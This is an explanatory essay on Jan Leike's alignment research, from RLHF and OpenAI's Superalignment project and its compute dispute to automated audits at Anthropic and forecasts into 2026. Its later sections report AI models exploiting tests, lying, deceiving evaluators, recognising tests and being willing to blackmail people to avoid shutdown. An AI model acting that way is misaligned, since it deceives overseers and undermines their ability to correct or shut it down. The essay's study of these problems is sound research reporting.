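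Leike had already agreed that RLHF would not be enough. In his February 2023 talk, he said he expected it to start failing once tasks became too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

Another criticism is that RLHF did more to sell AI than to make it safe. Christiano defended his earlier work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that the method mattered little to companies' income because imitation learning worked nearly as well. One commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter guessed that the effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Another reply credited ChatGPT to John Schulman's team at OpenAI and argued that the team would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway.

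The InstructGPT results give the critics some support. Labelers clearly preferred the RLHF model to one that only imitated demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. But these results cannot show how much sooner the race began, because that depends on what other developers would have done without this research.

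The main defense of RLHF as safety research is that more ambitious methods build on it. Researchers cannot test recursive reward modeling, for example, until RLHF works. According to Saunders and colleagues, an earlier project on summarization had tried a variant of recursive reward modeling. They did not try it in their own study. They showed that criticism helped people evaluate answers, but left training a model on those assisted evaluations to future work.

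## The Superalignment project and how its aims have fared

In 2022, Leike's alignment team at OpenAI had two halves. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, chiefly GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that would arise only with future models. Leike told AXRP that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, caused the two to separate. Once ChatGPT was a large product, it needed a lot of RLHF work. He said the alignment team "was never the place" for that, and other teams took it over. By July 2023, Leike thought more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, were doing what practical alignment used to do.

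The scalable half of the alignment work became Superalignment, and most of the earlier alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The split gave RLHF a far larger staff, but it left Leike's researchers without a product of their own. They depended on other teams to use their methods and on management for computing power.

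### The announcement of July 2023

Leike and Sutskever presented the project on July 5, 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody at OpenAI knew how to control it. They aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, by mid-2027. Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, made this his main research subject.

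The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and have it work out the rest. Leike and Sutskever listed three kinds of work that this would take:

1. **Training.** The team would work on scalable oversight and on generalization from easy tasks to hard ones.
2. **Validation.** It would automate the search for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings.
3. **Stress tests.** It would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

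In a footnote, they added that success would require enough evidence and argument to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

The team had about 20 people. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely that there would ever be more than 100, because most of the growth was to come from running copies of the automated researcher. When Filan asked where the project should be along the way, Leike worked backwards from the deadline:

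- **By mid-2025**, the team should have a good idea of which techniques would align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering.
- **By mid-2026**, the automated researcher should be mostly finished, if models were capable enough by then.
- **By mid-2027**, people should know how to align superintelligence, with the automated researcher's help.

Leike told Wiblin that the four years were a compromise between being ready early and setting a deadline the team could meet. He did not present them as a prediction of when superintelligence would arrive. If AI progress slowed, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the team failed, he said, it would have to tell the public.

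### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Leike's strategy depended on having a lot of compute, or computing power, because he wanted methods that gave better results the more of it his team used. One attempt, made before the announcement, used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Leike admitted that the explanations were mostly poor, but a program could produce and score thousands of them, so any improvement in the method would apply to a whole network at once. An automated researcher would use even more compute.

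According to Leike, "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus all it had ordered. He said the pledge was probably the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment. He also said OpenAI did not pledge more because people would then have doubted that it could keep the promise and still train leading models.

The wording allowed several readings. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in use or on order that month, the pledge could mean 20,000 chips in each of the four years, an average of 5,000, or almost none for three years and a great many in the fourth. Because the amount was fixed in 2023, its share of the total would also fall as the company grew. If OpenAI later had 500,000 chips, 20,000 would be 4% of them.

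One of Wiblin's listeners had noticed this and asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on capabilities even faster. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the increase there was much more than threefold. His reply didn't address whether alignment would keep up with capabilities, which was what the listener had asked.

### The end of the team

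In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever gave up his board seat and never came back to work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that Sutskever had no part in directing Superalignment from then on, so Leike in effect ran it alone for its last six months.

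Leike posted the words "I resigned" on May 15, 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. He gave his reasons two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time". He added that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

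Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI set every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the six said the problem worsened after the November crisis, when the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20% or when it would arrive.

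The six sources were anonymous, and they were not neutral, since they were close to a team that had lost its budget. But OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and two former members of the team, Leike and William Saunders, have described the shortage under their own names. Saunders, who had led the 2022 study of model-written criticism, testified to the US Senate that the leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). Tech Brew later cited a *New Yorker* finding that the team received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute.

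OpenAI responded publicly in the summer of 2024, after five senators asked Altman about the 20% in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. According to NDTV, the company replied that it would keep the promise over several years and that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company.

OpenAI was partly right. It had said in the announcement that many teams would contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". The four years also run until mid-2027, so nobody could prove in 2024 that the company had broken its word. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as separate and already under way. Counting all safety research towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep. The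 team that OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem also no longer existed to use the compute.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this as a shift from research on future models to testing the ones in development. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for bringing safety researchers closer to everyone else, while granting that critics had reason to be skeptical. Many of the people the new structure was meant for did not stay. Fortune (2024) reported that those who had left by August 2024 included Collin Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong experiments, and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on InstructGPT.

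### Leike at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic soon after he resigned. The alignment team there reunites the work of the two halves of his old OpenAI team. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a web page about the team, lists both training Claude, the company's AI model, and research on evaluation and oversight. Leike's exact position in late 2026 is uncertain. In January 2026 he wrote about the work of Anthropic's alignment researchers as one of them, but that September Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, identified Evan Hubinger as alignment science lead. This alone does not show that Leike had left or changed jobs, since a team can have more than one leader.

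In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), his fullest recent assessment, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic than ever. But he had been "pretty nervous" a year earlier, when companies had begun to train their models with much more reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers had long feared that such training would teach models to pursue goals of their own and to hide them.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the tests. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and Leike says its o3 "lies a lot". Most of the models he discussed were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived more than any previous model, though Anthropic corrected most of this before release. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries in early 2025, and now says that it "didn't age well".

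He changed his mind mainly because of a set of automated audits. In these, one AI system tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a second reads the record and judges it. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude 4 models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved too, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

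Leike concluded that simple remedies work. To stop models from taking harmful actions on their own initiative, his colleagues added some example answers and practice tasks, and some artificial data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behavior in Anthropic's tests was close to zero.

The audits relate to a worry Leike described to Filan in 2023. He was more afraid of a system that was "probably fine" than of an obviously misaligned one, which nobody would release. With a "probably fine" system, some experts would still be uneasy, but the company would lose a great deal of money for every week it waited. His answer was better measurement, and he considers the audits the best measure available, though a very imperfect one.

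A model might behave well in these tests because it recognizes them as tests. Leike reported that Anthropic found and removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognizing tests, and that the model then became less suspicious and better behaved. If the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test, reducing its suspicion should have made its behavior worse. This supports Leike's view, but it is evidence from only one model, and he said he could not speak for other companies' models.

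The other weakness is that a low rate means less when developers have trained against the failure they are measuring. In 2023 Leike told Wiblin that tests of alignment should stay separate from training, because "you don't want to train on the test". Anthropic's remedies targeted a failure that researchers already knew about, so their success shows that developers can remove such a failure once they have found it, but is weaker evidence about failures they have not found.

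### What remained unsolved

Leike did not think any of this solved the problem he had taken on at OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers could still read and understand what their models wrote. Once they cannot, he wrote, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Leike admitted that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight had focused for much of 2025 on what he called "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear right answer, and had not made much progress. He was not sure why. His best guess was that thinking longer did not help on the fuzzy tasks for which his team had reliable labels, so its methods had nothing to improve. This bears on the whole agenda because recursive reward modeling was meant for tasks of this kind in 2018.

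Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. Leike argued that AI could still automate much of it, because researchers can measure parts of it. They can score work on weak-to-strong generalization by the performance gap recovered, and work on current models by the audits. For other parts, they could write a detailed marking scheme and revise it until models stopped finding ways to cheat. If models lacked judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, researchers could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments to check the results.

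Claude was writing almost all of Leike's colleagues' research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of 2025. It ran standard experiments with little help and read most of the records of model behavior. It had also passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives job applicants. On these grounds, Leike wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Less than three years earlier, he had found GPT-4 almost useless for such work.

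According to a footnote to the essay, managers of alignment teams at Anthropic said in an informal poll in late 2025 that they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Those willing to give up 25% must have believed that three people with the tools could do at least as much as four without them, a gain of a third per person. Giving up 10% implies a gain of about 11%. These are low estimates, since the tools may have helped more than enough to make up for the lost staff, and newer models are more capable. But in 2023 Leike was hoping for gains of tenfold to a thousandfold.

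One reader replied that Leike had overlooked a danger in replacing many human researchers with copies of one model. Scientists catch each other's errors partly because they make different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss it in one case out of five. The reader added that people cannot solve this by checking only the parts that need judgment, because a model makes small judgments everywhere, even in choosing which results to plot. Repeating experiments, as Leike proposed, would catch chance errors but might never reveal a shared blind spot if the same model did every repetition.

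### The forecasts and the position in late 2026

Hubinger had already argued a less hopeful case inside Anthropic. In November 2025, under the name evhub, he published a version of it as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and thanked Leike among others for comments. He wrote that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average person would want, it would be a close call, and he would probably pick Claude. But he remained "very worried about alignment in the future".

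The two agree that current models are fairly well aligned and that nobody has solved alignment for much more capable ones. They disagree about how much the alignment of current models should reassure anyone about later ones. Leike had already argued for aiming only at a human-level researcher. He added that progress would be gradual, so developers could improve their safeguards with each model. This requires the safeguards to improve as fast as the models do, and Leike conceded that they might not. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

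By September 2026 that concern had become public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger also said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

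Current models also still misbehaved. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken, both in tests and in its own daily use. Hiscott and Hendrycks also described concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder than earlier models to monitor for misaligned behavior. Both accounts count against reading Leike's figures for 2025 as a sign that alignment of current systems was nearly finished, though neither contradicts the figures themselves, which covered particular behaviors in particular tests.

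AI's abilities have come closer than its alignment to the timeline Leike gave Filan. The goal for mid-2025 was to know which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy. By the end of that year, Leike's team at Anthropic had good techniques for current models, but his account of the fuzzy tasks shows that important research problems were still open. The researcher was meant to be mostly finished by mid-2026. That goal was in sight in January, but Hubinger's remark in September makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had by then built a researcher it trusted with the alignment problem.

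This is only a rough test of the 2023 plan, because Leike set those dates for a project that was supposed to get a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and he left after ten months without receiving it. The final date, mid-2027, has not yet passed. To meet it by the standard he and Sutskever set, someone would have to convince other alignment researchers that the problem is solved, and in January 2026 Leike still called it unsolved.
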